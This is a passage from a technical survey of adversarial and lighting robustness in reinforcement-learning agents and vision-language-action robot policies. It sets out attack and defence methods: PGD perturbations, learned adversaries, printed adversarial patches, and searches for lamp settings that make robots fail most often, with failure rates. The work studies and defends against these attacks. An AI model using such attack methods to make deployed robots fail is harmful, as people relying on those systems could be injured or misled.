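| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

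By 2020, these methods had almost solved the problem of one-grey-level PGD attacks on these four games, with little or no loss of performance in ordinary play. Results are less predictable when perturbations are larger than those used in training. For example, SA-DQN plays Pong perfectly at three grey levels but loses almost every point at five.

Robust training lowered scores in ordinary play more on some games with many different levels. In Jumper, from the ProcGen benchmark, it lowered the clean score on the training levels from 8.69 to 6.59. In Fruitbot, also from ProcGen, the protection carried over to levels the agent had never seen. The ordinary and robust agents both scored about 26.1 on these levels without an attack, but under an attack at 5/255 the ordinary agent fell to 8.5 and the robust one only to 25.8.

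Like FGSM, PGD is designed only to change the agent's action, so all these scores are probably higher than the agents' worst-case scores. On Freeway, the RADIAL agent scored slightly more under attack. The choice of attack can greatly affect the score. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on a simulated hopping robot that observes its joints instead of images, a robustly trained agent scored 3,698 under one standard attack and 1,224 under the strongest.

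For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues also compute a "greedy worst-case reward". At each step, they use the interval bounds to list every action that a perturbation might cause, and make the agent take the one with the lowest value. SA-DQN's score on RoadRunner at 1/255 is 44,300 under PGD but 0 by this measure. The true worst case could be close to either number, because PGD may have missed a much stronger attack, or the intervals may include actions that no real perturbation can cause.

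### Training against a learned adversary

PGD attacks one frame at a time, but an attacker who plans ahead could do more damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the strongest adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

This suggests training two networks alternately. The adversary learns to hurt the current policy, then the policy learns to do well against the current adversary. Zhang and other researchers proposed this method, called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in 2021 (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*).

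The three-state example shows how training in turns can fail. Suppose the agent has learned to move in state 1 and stay elsewhere. The adversary learns to swap the states. The agent then learns that seeing state 2 means it is in state 1, so it reverses its rule and earns 100 again. The adversary can then show the true states, and the agent earns nothing. If each side fully adapts before the other responds, this cycle can repeat forever without reaching a compromise such as the coin toss.

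Images also make the adversary harder to train, because an adversary for an Atari agent has to choose 7,056 pixel values per frame, while the agent chooses among at most 18 actions. As in the two-step attack from the previous section, the adversary could instead learn which bad action to aim for and then compute the pixels by gradient. Even so, doing well against a learned adversary does not prove that the agent is robust to adversaries that training failed to find.

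### Defences for vision-language-action models

A VLA has billions of parameters and has undergone long pretraining, so retraining all of it under attack would take a lot of compute. Recent defences retrain only the visual encoder. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) starts with a patch of random pixels and the original encoder. In each round, several attack steps make the patch more harmful, and the encoder then trains against it. The patch occasionally restarts from random pixels, presumably so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

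Adversarial training normally has to be repeated for each new task. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether robustness learned on some tasks can protect a policy specialised for another. They took the change that adversarial training made to the encoder on the first tasks and applied it to the new policy's encoder. The new policy needs no adversarial training of its own and runs no extra components. Even a change learned from one source task helped on tasks that weren't used to learn it.

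Averaging the changes from several source tasks makes the combined change too small. If four changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their average is half as long as each one. Jinquan Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average but set its length from the lengths of the original changes. This worked better than plain averaging on three types of VLA, although they found attacks that it didn't cover well.

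On a real PiPER robot arm, the method raised the average success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, but the arm still failed more than half the time. Defences for VLAs are much further from solving their problem than RADIAL was on Pong, but they face a harder problem. A printed patch can turn black pixels white, while the Atari agents trained against changes of one grey level.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) lists two alternatives to retraining for related models that only describe or classify images. One updates the model's parameters while it is in use, and the other cleans up the image or its features without changing the model. The first adds computation at every use, which is a bigger problem for a robot that must choose several actions per second than for a program that labels photographs.

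### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so they are of little use for large networks that weren't trained for them. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy images, so it can't change the average by much.

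Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to each action of a DQN agent. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and average the Q-values over many noisy copies. After rescaling the averages to lie between 0 and 1, let q₁ be the best action's value and q₂ the second best's. The action then can't change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

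where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius r is 0.013. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change one pixel by three grey levels, or all 7,056 pixels of a frame by about 0.04 of a grey level each.

More noise makes the first factor larger, but it also obscures the game, which brings the two averages closer together. Fan Wu and colleagues could use a σ as high as 1.0 in Freeway, but only 0.01 to 0.03 suited most agents in Pong. Of the nine training methods they tested, RADIAL gave the largest certified radii in Freeway, and SA-DQN with a convex relaxation gave the largest in Pong. Ordinary training, training with added noise and simple adversarial training did much worse in Freeway, and extra smoothing noise barely helped them, so smoothing works best on agents that are already robust.

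The main drawback is computation, since the network has to process many noisy copies of each frame before every action. Because the averages come from a finite sample, the certificate holds only with high probability.

Guaranteeing individual actions doesn't automatically guarantee the score. If 20 steps of a game lack a certificate and three actions are possible at each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways the game could go. Fan Wu and colleagues use shortcuts to search these possibilities, but the search requires a deterministic game, and in Pong it gave useful bounds only for very small perturbations.

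Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. The agent adds noise to each frame once and then acts as usual, so playing costs almost nothing extra. The attacker has a budget B for the Euclidean length of all the perturbations in the episode together, and may save it for the moments that matter. If the noisy agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it wins with probability at least

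Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

An agent that wins 95% of the time is guaranteed to win at least 74% of the time if B = σ, but only 36% if B = 2σ.

The demanding step here is computing the certificate, which took 10,000 episodes for each agent. This is easy in simulation, but a real robot that needs a minute per episode would have to run nonstop for about a week.

In a version of Pong that ends after one point, the guaranteed score was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack. For a full game to 21 points, the certificate gave no useful guarantee, because the formula has to allow for games in which one early perturbation ruins all later play, even though points in Pong are nearly independent. More recently, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) made a large certified radius part of the training objective, instead of only measuring it afterwards.

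### What "certified robust" covers

The phrase can refer to three quite different guarantees:

| Method | What can't change | Which image changes | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on action values (SA-DQN, RADIAL) | The chosen action | Any pixel by up to ε | Only in the frames someone has checked |
| CROP, per action | The smoothed agent's action | Euclidean length up to r in one frame | Only in the frames someone has checked, with high probability |
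| Policy Smoothing | A minimum expected score | Euclidean length up to B over the whole episode | In new episodes of the same game, with 95% confidence |

The budgets in the third column aren't comparable. Changing every pixel by one grey level in 100 frames of Pong, about the time it takes to play one point, gives a total Euclidean length of 3.3. With σ = 0.1, that is 33 times σ, far more than the smoothing formula can cover. Smoothing easily covers a change of two grey levels to one pixel in one frame, which has a length of only 0.008, but a one-grey-level certificate doesn't cover that change.

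Certificates also apply only to the frames that were checked. SA-DQN's bounds covered every action in the Pong games that Zhang and colleagues tested, so they could guarantee the score for those starting conditions, but not for others. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" for their own method because they find it misleading. They point out that such training can't provide certificates for unseen data.

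A certificate for actions, like a small generalisation gap, doesn't show that an agent plays well, since an agent that always presses the same button has an unlimited certified radius. Demanding too much robustness can even make a task impossible, if B(s) grows to include images of states where a different action is right. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) warns of a similar problem, that VLAs robust to illumination can become blind to colour.

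Ordinary lighting changes far exceed these budgets. Dimming the lamp by 30% in the left-right example changes the average brightness on the target's side by 36 grey levels, while the Atari agents trained with a budget of one. A certificate for one grey level gives no guarantee under such a change, and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found ordinary agents more robust than SA-DQN and RADIAL to some changes in brightness.

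Certificates for lighting are possible in principle, because a dimmer lamp changes all the pixels together. In the two-pixel example, halving the light changes the pixels from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.35 and 0.2. If each pixel could vary independently within its range, left's lead could shrink to zero. But if both pixels dim by the same factor, the lead never falls below 0.3, so the action is safe at every brightness in between. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest extending RADIAL to brightness and contrast in this way as future work.

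## Whether adversarial and everyday visual changes expose the same weakness

Adversarial training would be far more useful if it also protected policies against ordinary changes in lighting. A simple argument suggests that it should:

1. Adversarial attacks find directions in which a policy is very sensitive. A direction here is a pattern of brightening and darkening across the pixels.
2. Changes in lighting also move the image along those directions.
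3. Adversarial training makes the policy less sensitive along them, so it should also reduce the damage from lighting.

An image of 7,056 pixels can change in 7,056 independent directions, and a policy may react strongly to some and ignore others. Adversarial attacks search for and find directions to which the policy is sensitive. It is much less certain that lighting changes images along the same directions. A new lamp can also change an image far more than the perturbations allowed in adversarial training.

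### Uniform brightness in the linear example

The earlier linear example has 28,224 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.001. An attacker who moves each input by 0.005 in the more harmful direction lowers the gap between the two best actions by 0.141.

A uniform change in brightness moves every input by the same amount β. The gap then changes by

β Σᵢ wᵢ = 28,224 × β × w̄

where w̄ is the mean of the weights with their signs included. If w̄ is 0.0001, dimming every input by 0.05 lowers the gap by

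28,224 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.141

This is the same damage as the attack causes, but each input changes ten times as much, by about 13 grey levels instead of just over one.

The factor of ten is the ratio of the mean absolute weight to w̄. If all the weights are the same size, a ratio of ten means that 55% are positive and 45% negative. With an equal split, uniform dimming would not affect the gap, but the attack would work as well as before. If every weight were positive, uniform dimming would be the best attack. With random signs, w̄ would typically be only about 0.000006, and the inputs would have to dim uniformly by 0.84 to have the same effect.

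Adversarial training could therefore remove the sensitivity to attacks but leave the sensitivity to dimming. If it cuts the mean absolute weight to 0.0001 but leaves all the weights positive, the attack becomes a tenth as strong, but dimming the image by 0.05 still lowers the gap by 0.141.

The argument does hold for very small changes. If no perturbation within a budget ε can change the action, then neither can a uniform offset of up to ε, because the offset is one of those perturbations.

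### A comparison on five Atari games

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz compared adversarial attacks with simple changes to the whole image. The comparison starts from a function ξ(s,π), which specifies how to change the image of state s when the agent follows policy π. The function is a high-sensitivity direction if:

- the changed image is within a perceptual distance d of the original in every state;
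- the expected return with the changed images is less than a fraction δ of the usual return.

A policy-independent direction is a function ξ(s) that uses no information about the policy and still meets both conditions for every policy in some set. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the preferred action, depends on the policy. The simplest policy-independent change alters contrast and brightness:

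ŝ(i,j) = α s(i,j) + β

Here s(i,j) is the value of one pixel, α scales the contrast and β shifts the brightness.

The perceptual distance is LPIPS, which passes both images through a trained vision network and compares the features at several layers. It squares the weighted differences, averages them over all positions and adds up the layers. The damage to the policy is its impact:

impact = (normal score − score with changed images) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

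In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent whose score drops from 21 to −20.8 has an impact of 41.8/42, or 0.995. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Game | α, β | Attack: impact | Attack: distance | Brightness-contrast: impact | Brightness-contrast: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1.2, 40 | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.966 | 0.031 |
| JamesBond | 0.9, 20 | 0.451 | 0.262 | 0.913 | 0.011 |
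| Pong | 1.7, 40 | 0.995 | 0.613 | 1.000 | 0.219 |
| Riverraid | 2.4, −275 | 0.928 | 0.271 | 0.951 | 0.215 |
| TimePilot | 2.4, −260 | 0.567 | 0.134 | 0.663 | 0.105 |

The brightness-contrast change had a smaller perceptual distance than the attack in all five games and a higher impact in four. The difference in impact was most striking in JamesBond, where the agent averaged 285 points under attack and 45 with the brightness-contrast change, with standard errors of 25 and 7. In TimePilot, the difference was well within the errors.

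Korkmaz also blurred, compressed, rotated and shifted the images. Shifting the JamesBond image by a single pixel had an impact of 0.865. Rotations and shifts are more like moving the camera than changing the lighting, but they confirm that an agent can fail badly on image changes made without any information from its network.

### Why the comparison favours the simple changes

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises Euclidean length rather than LPIPS, and it doesn't aim to lower the score. Other attacks could therefore have a larger impact than the 0.451 it had in JamesBond, and a search that constrained LPIPS would probably find smaller distances. The results show that simple changes can be about as harmful as a standard attack, but not that they are more harmful than the strongest one.

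The settings also differ from game to game, and some are extreme. The Riverraid values, with results cut off at 0 and 255, turn every pixel below 115 black and every pixel above 220 white, which few changes in lighting would do. If someone chose the settings by watching an agent's score, the settings also contain some information about the policy. The JamesBond setting is better evidence because it is much milder, changing no pixel by more than 20 grey levels.

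LPIPS is a doubtful measure for these games because it was built for natural images. Atari screens have flat colours and tiny objects, and LPIPS averages differences over all positions, so the distance can be small even if an important object disappears. In Pong, blurring had an LPIPS distance of only 0.035 but an impact of 1.0. The blur filter replaced each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood, which erases any isolated object of two by two pixels or less. If it erased the ball, the agent lost information it needed.

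### Brightness and adversarially trained agents

Korkmaz then tested agents trained with RADIAL and with SA-DDQN, a close variant of SA-DQN. When Korkmaz varied only brightness, offsets β from 3.1 to 20 made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary one. The ordinary agents were also more robust across wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

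A setting such as β = −275 only makes sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255, so these offsets are 3.1 to 20 grey levels, or 3 to 20 times the typical perturbation budget in training of one grey level (1/255).

Offsets of a few grey levels are common with real cameras. In Cowling's robot tests, the front camera's images were on average 3.6 grey levels brighter in normal light than in the training recordings. In dim light, the front camera's images were 1.8 levels darker than in training, and the wrist camera's were 33 levels darker.

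Adversarial training gives no guarantee against changes outside its budget, but that doesn't explain why it would do harm, since the ordinary agents had no guarantee either and kept playing. Suppose a gap in a linear network just survives an attack of one grey level. A uniform offset of 3.1 levels can close that gap only if the mean weight w̄ is at least 32% of the mean absolute weight. If the weights are equal in size, this requires at least 66% of them to have the same sign. At 20 levels, 52.5% would be enough. A collapse at 3.1 levels would therefore suggest that the trained network responds strongly to overall brightness.

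This collapse is hard to reconcile with some of Oikarinen and colleagues' scores. A perturbation budget of 5/255 allows a uniform offset of five grey levels, and their RADIAL agent still played Pong perfectly under PGD at that budget. If smaller offsets ruin agents like the RADIAL one, PGD missed a very simple and damaging perturbation. Otherwise, the two groups' agents or image processing must have differed. Testing PGD and brightness offsets on the same agents would show which explanation is right.

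Korkmaz's other comparison gives much weaker support to the claim of harm. Korkmaz applied six image changes to three kinds of agent in two games, using the same settings as for the ordinary agents. Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95. Because performance collapsed in nearly every case, the test can't show which kind of agent is more robust.

All four of the lower impacts belong to adversarially trained agents:

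| Change and game | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, BankHeist | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Blur, Pong | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Brightness-contrast, BankHeist | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |

Blur barely affected SA-DDQN in BankHeist, but it severely impaired the other two agents. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the tests that varied the strength of each change, especially the brightness tests.

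Korkmaz's later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), provides similar evidence. It computes the most sensitive direction in each state that an agent visited, then finds the single direction that best represents them all. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the direction from one run fits the states of another. Two ordinary runs in BankHeist scored 0.84, but two in Pong scored only 0.49, and a Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the Pong score to 0.04. The direction in which a policy is most sensitive thus depends partly on which states it visits.

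Korkmaz also found that certified robust training gave policies different sensitive directions, which fluctuated much more over time. Removing a policy's sensitivity along the directions an attack finds may therefore make it sensitive along new ones. This finding does not show whether changes in lighting move images along those new directions.

Korkmaz again reports in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* that ordinary agents are more robust to natural changes. All of these results come from one author, and there seems to be no independent replication or published reply. Atari is also a narrow test, because its screens contain no lamps, shadows or reflections.

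### Low and high spatial frequencies

Korkmaz attributes the harm to spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like the light fading along a wall, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like fine texture. For an image of I × J pixels, the strength of the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other is

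F(u,v) = (1/IJ) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x,y) e^(−2πi(ux/I + vy/J))

where i is the square root of −1. Adding β to every pixel changes only F(0,0), the average brightness, because every other wave has equal amounts of light and dark. In the linear example, w̄ is likewise the zero-frequency part of the weights.

In Riverraid, the Carlini-Wagner attack added energy at high frequencies, while the brightness-contrast change reduced it at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that training against high-frequency changes leaves a policy more vulnerable in other parts of the spectrum. But the reduction at low frequencies depends on the brightness and contrast settings. The Riverraid setting darkens every pixel with a value below 196, whereas the BankHeist setting brightens the image and so must increase F(0,0), the zero-frequency term.

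A pixel budget allows a low-frequency change, such as a uniform offset of one grey level, just as it allows fine noise of the same size. Explaining the harm also requires that adversarial training make the network rely more on low frequencies, and the direct evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. When they added noise at only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites work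 by Tsuzuku and Sato, also from 2019, for the same pattern.

Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy on realistic image changes, averaged over five strengths of each:

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
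| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |

The adversarially trained network is less accurate than the ordinary one under changed brightness, contrast and fog, but it is also 9 points less accurate on unaltered images. Relative to each network's accuracy on unaltered images, the adversarially trained network loses almost nothing when brightness changes and 10 points when contrast changes, while the ordinary network loses 1 and 14 points. The adversarially trained network loses more only under fog, where its accuracy drops by 15 points instead of 6. These results support a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to fog, but they don't indicate that adversarial training makes a classifier more sensitive to brightness.

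Frequency alone doesn't predict what training will achieve. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. One difference is that fog reduces the contrast of whatever is in the image, while the noise adds an unrelated pattern. A lamp also creates shadows and highlights that depend on the scene, so frequencies don't fully describe its effect.

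### Searching for the worst lamp

Some researchers search for the lamp settings that make a policy fail most often. They use the policy's failures to guide the search, as an attacker would, but they vary only a few lamp settings instead of thousands of pixels.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, described a simulated light by its position (x,y), radius σ and intensity I. The added light at a point z is

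L(z) = I exp(−‖z − (x,y)‖² / 2σ²)

Their algorithm draws ten settings from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the policy under each, and moves the distribution towards the most harmful ones. It repeats this 50 times. A setting scores higher the more it changes the policy's actions, with a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus matters because a robot can often still complete the task when its movements change. The limits on the settings rule out images that are completely white or black.

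*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* describes a similar search with a coloured spotlight. The search varies the spotlight's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle, and tries 300 settings. The chosen setting then stays the same in every test episode. The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Light | Usual lighting | Random settings | Worst settings found |
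|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Point light | 23.5% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Point light | 4.7% | 26.0% | 48.0% |
| UniVLA | Point light | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | Point light | 4.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| SmolVLA | Coloured spotlight | 23.7% | 84.8% | 100% |
| OpenVLA | Coloured spotlight | 32.1% | – | 92.3% |

With the point light, the search raised failure rates by 7 to 25 percentage points over random settings. With the coloured spotlight, random settings alone made SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fail most of the time, and the search added another 15 points. SmolVLA's training images contained no such colours, so the spotlight is mainly a test of unfamiliar lighting.

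Searching for the worst lamp settings helps estimate the most damage a lamp can do to a policy's performance, though the search may miss the worst case. It doesn't measure how often a robot will encounter those settings. A policy that fails under one setting in a hundred could succeed in nearly every random trial but fail when tested on the setting a search finds.

A model that copes well with changes in lighting can still fail under other visual changes. When Liu and colleagues searched for the worst place to put an ordinary picture on the table, π0.5 failed 46.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% under the worst light. UniVLA failed less often than OpenVLA-OFT under the worst light, but more often with the picture in its worst position (63.8% compared with 56.0%).

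### Searches that get many tries

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied only the overall light intensity for agents that follow instructions to navigate simulated homes. In a first test over 200 episodes, the SPOC agent's success rate rose and fell irregularly as the intensity changed, with nearly ten points between the best and worst results.

They then searched for a harmful intensity separately for each episode. Among the episodes in which SPOC had found the requested object under the usual light, it failed in 23.2% with a random intensity and in 60.4% with the intensity found by the search.

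The search has an advantage that has nothing to do with finding a weakness. It can try many intensities and stops at the first failure. If each random intensity independently causes failure 23.2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in four tries is

1 − (1 − 0.232)⁴ ≈ 65%

So the 60.4% could come largely from repeated tries. Because the agent also chooses its actions partly at random, some episodes would probably fail on another try under the same light. Rerunning the episodes without any change would show how many.

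Switching the light on and off at chosen moments raised the failure rate to 96.2%. Switching it equally often at random moments raised it to 85.9%, so most of the increase came from the switching itself, not its timing. Turning the light off reduced its intensity to zero, which can remove information from the image as well as change its appearance.

### A dim room and a coloured spotlight

Everyday and deliberately chosen lighting changes can have different effects, as two experiments with the same type of low-cost arm illustrate. In Cowling's experiment, SmolVLA and π0.5 did about as well with less than a tenth of the usual room light as they did under normal lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, a coloured spotlight cut SmolVLA's success rate at putting a red ball in a bin from 67.5% to 0%, and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%, with 40 trials in each condition.

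Both experiments used automatic exposure and white balance, which can compensate for a darker room but not for a strongly coloured beam on part of the scene. The tasks and training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lamp. Still, the results show that, even for the same two models, tolerating a dim room is poor evidence of tolerating every lamp.

Worst-case training can help with lighting if the changes used in training include lighting. Hanqing Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on harmful scenes found by their searches. Its failure rate under the worst lighting fell from 12.3% to 6.3%, while its failure rate in the usual scenes rose from 4.0% to 5.0%. Limiting changes to one grey level per pixel excludes almost all changes in lighting.

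## Varying appearance during training

Researchers can vary the lighting in training images instead of training against tiny pixel changes. They can randomise the lights, textures and colours of each scene in a simulator (domain randomisation) or alter copies of images they have already collected (data augmentation).

Domain randomisation is older than deep learning in robotics. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising all aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest.

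### Making reality one more variation

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. For each image, they drew the following at random:

- the textures of the table, floor, background, robot and objects, each of which was a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern;
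- the number of lights, and their positions, directions and highlights;
- the positions of the objects, and up to ten distractors of various shapes;
- the camera's position, angle and field of view, within narrow limits;
- the type and amount of image noise.

The training images looked nothing like photographs. The argument for using them is that a network trained to find a cube under hundreds of thousands of random textures can't depend on any one of them, so a real table should affect it no more than another random texture would.

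Tobin and colleagues tested this on 480 webcam images of eight geometric objects, without controlling the light in the room. The average error was about 1.0 cm for an object alone, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm when something partly hid the object. In simulation, the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Real images were therefore harder for the network than another simulated variation, but it was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasps in clutter.

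This network only estimated positions. Tobin and colleagues credit Sadeghi and Levine with an earlier policy that learned to fly in varied simulated scenes and then controlled a real quadrotor.

### Random lamps and the left-right agent

The left-right agent from the first section shows how random lighting can change what a policy learns. Suppose one half of the image has a brightness of 120 and the other 80, with the target on the brighter side. Under a lamp of relative strength k, a threshold on the left half's brightness works if it lies between 80k and 120k.

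If training draws k between 0.9 and 1.2, any threshold between 96 and 108 gets a perfect score. The agent can still learn a threshold, but it will fail at k = 0.7.

If training draws k between 0.7 and 1.3, no threshold works, because it would have to be above 104 and below 84. So the agent must use something else in the image. Comparing the two halves works under any lamp that lights both sides equally, even one far outside the training range. So the training range doesn't have to cover every lamp, as long as it is wide enough to rule out the shortcut.

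A deep network might instead learn a more complicated rule that works only within the training range. Even if it learns the comparison, varying overall brightness, however widely, doesn't prepare the agent for a lighting change that affects only one half. If a new lamp adds 50 to the right half alone, the readings become 120 and 130 when the target is on the left, so the comparison fails.

### Narrow ranges, missing effects and harder training

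Performance can drop sharply just outside the training range. Peng, Fu and colleagues trained the robot policy π0.5 in simulation with the camera rotated by 0 to 20 degrees (*What to Ignore, What to React*, 2026). Its success rate averaged 71% within that range, but fell to 28% at 24 degrees and 21% at 28 degrees.

Widening the randomisation ranges doesn't help with effects that the simulator can't produce. If a renderer doesn't draw reflections, varying its lights won't prepare a policy for a mirrored tabletop. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) argue for more realistic images instead. They cite a finding by Khanna and colleagues that about 200 high-quality scenes can be better for training than about 10,000 automatically generated ones. Variety alone is not enough, but developers can combine it with realism by randomising realistic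 scenes.

Randomisation can also make the task harder to learn. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to push a cube onto a disc. Randomising the colours lowered its average return in the original scene from 14.5 to 9.3. In new colours, the return was 7.8 with randomisation and 7.2 without it. These differences are within the spread between runs, but they illustrate how randomisation can shrink the generalisation gap without much improving the agent's performance in new colours.

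### A robot hand and a growing range

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, developed at OpenAI. The algorithm generates random simulations that become more varied and more difficult as training proceeds, instead of using ranges fixed in advance. The team used it to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube without any training on the real robot.

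The system had separate networks for vision and control. A convolutional network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. The control policy chose movements using this estimate and the fingertip positions, which came from a motion-capture system. The policy never received an image, so the random lights and colours could help only the vision network.

The result is therefore weaker evidence about visual policies than it may seem. In some experiments, even the angles of the cube's faces came from sensors inside the cube (with a mean error of 5.9 degrees) rather than from the cameras. Akkaya and colleagues also improved performance significantly by calibrating the simulated hand against the real one, so simulator accuracy still mattered even with random variation.

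### Altering images after the agent has collected them

Many reinforcement learners store their experience and train on it repeatedly. Data augmentation can alter each stored image in a new way every time the learner uses it. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, compare several kinds:

- RAD, a method by Laskin and colleagues, crops the image at a random place. Cutting an 84×84 square from a 100×100 image allows 17 × 17 = 289 different crops.
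- DrQ, by Kostrikov and colleagues, shifts the image slightly in a random direction.
- Random convolution, which Lee and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning, passes the image through a layer of random filters. Each new colour value is a random weighted sum of nearby old ones. This changes colours and fine texture but mostly leaves outlines in place.
- Random overlay blends the image equally with an unrelated photograph.

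Colour jitter, another common choice, randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

Laskin and colleagues compared many augmentations for RAD. According to Hansen and colleagues, the RAD and DrQ studies both found that small crops and shifts help agents learn from fewer frames, while most other augmentations slow learning or make it diverge.

However, crops and shifts bring no significant improvement in new environments. This makes sense for changes in lighting, because crops and shifts move pixels without changing their colour or brightness. Training on shifted images also does not directly teach the encoder to keep its features stable under new lighting, and Lyu and colleagues consider such stability the most important way to reduce the generalisation gap.

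### Why strong augmentation disturbs Q-learning

Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards the target

q = r + γ max_a′ Q_tgt(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and Q_tgt is a slowly updated copy of the same network. Using the network's own estimate as part of its target is called bootstrapping.

In image classification, a recoloured photograph of a cat still has the label "cat". In RAD and DrQ, however, the training target is computed from the next image s′, which is randomly augmented along with the current one, so the same experience can have a different target each time the network trains on it.

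Some of this noise averages out, but a consistent error doesn't. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values augmented images 0.5 too low. Each target is then 0.495 too low. The network learns the lower value, which makes the targets for earlier states lower still. If nothing corrected the difference, the error would approach

0.5 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 49.5

or about half the highest possible return. In practice, training on augmented images should reduce the difference, so this is a pessimistic calculation.

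Hansen and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call over-regularisation. If the network can't fit the augmented images well, its errors on them dominate training and also worsen its estimates for ordinary images, even when the target is clean.

### How SVEA keeps the target clean

SVEA (stabilised Q-value estimation under augmentation), the method that Hansen and colleagues propose, addresses both problems. It never applies strong augmentation to the next image, and it trains on a clean and an augmented copy of the current one. If s_aug is the augmented copy, the loss is

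L = E[α(Q(s,a) − q)² + β(Q(s_aug,a) − q)²]

Both terms use the same q, computed from the clean next image, and α and β are usually both 0.5. A clean image has no strong augmentation, but it still gets the small random shift applied to every image.

Hansen and colleagues combine this loss with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a separate policy network to choose actions with high Q-values. The policy trains only on clean images, but it uses the encoder that the Q-network has trained on both clean and altered images. The policy is therefore only indirectly robust, and it might choose different actions for two images that have the same Q-value but different features.

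One experiment tested SVEA with parts removed, on a task where a simulated figure must walk. It used random convolution as the strong augmentation and averaged scores over five runs.

| Method | Training scene | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, no strong augmentation | 892 | 520 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 560 | 569 |
| Clean target, augmented current images only | 596 | 569 |
| Augmented target, both kinds of current image | 872 | 605 |
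| SVEA | 833 | 760 |

In this task, most of the improvement came from training on both kinds of current image, which raised the score in the training scene by more than 200 points. Cleaning the target hardly affected that score. The clean target may have helped with new colours, where the score was 760 with it and 605 without. But the standard deviation was almost 150 for both, so five runs aren't enough to be confident. Hansen and colleagues also found that DrQ's instability varied greatly between tasks.

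### The colour and video tests

Hansen and Wang created the DMControl Generalization Benchmark to test agents trained in one fixed scene. It has four tests:

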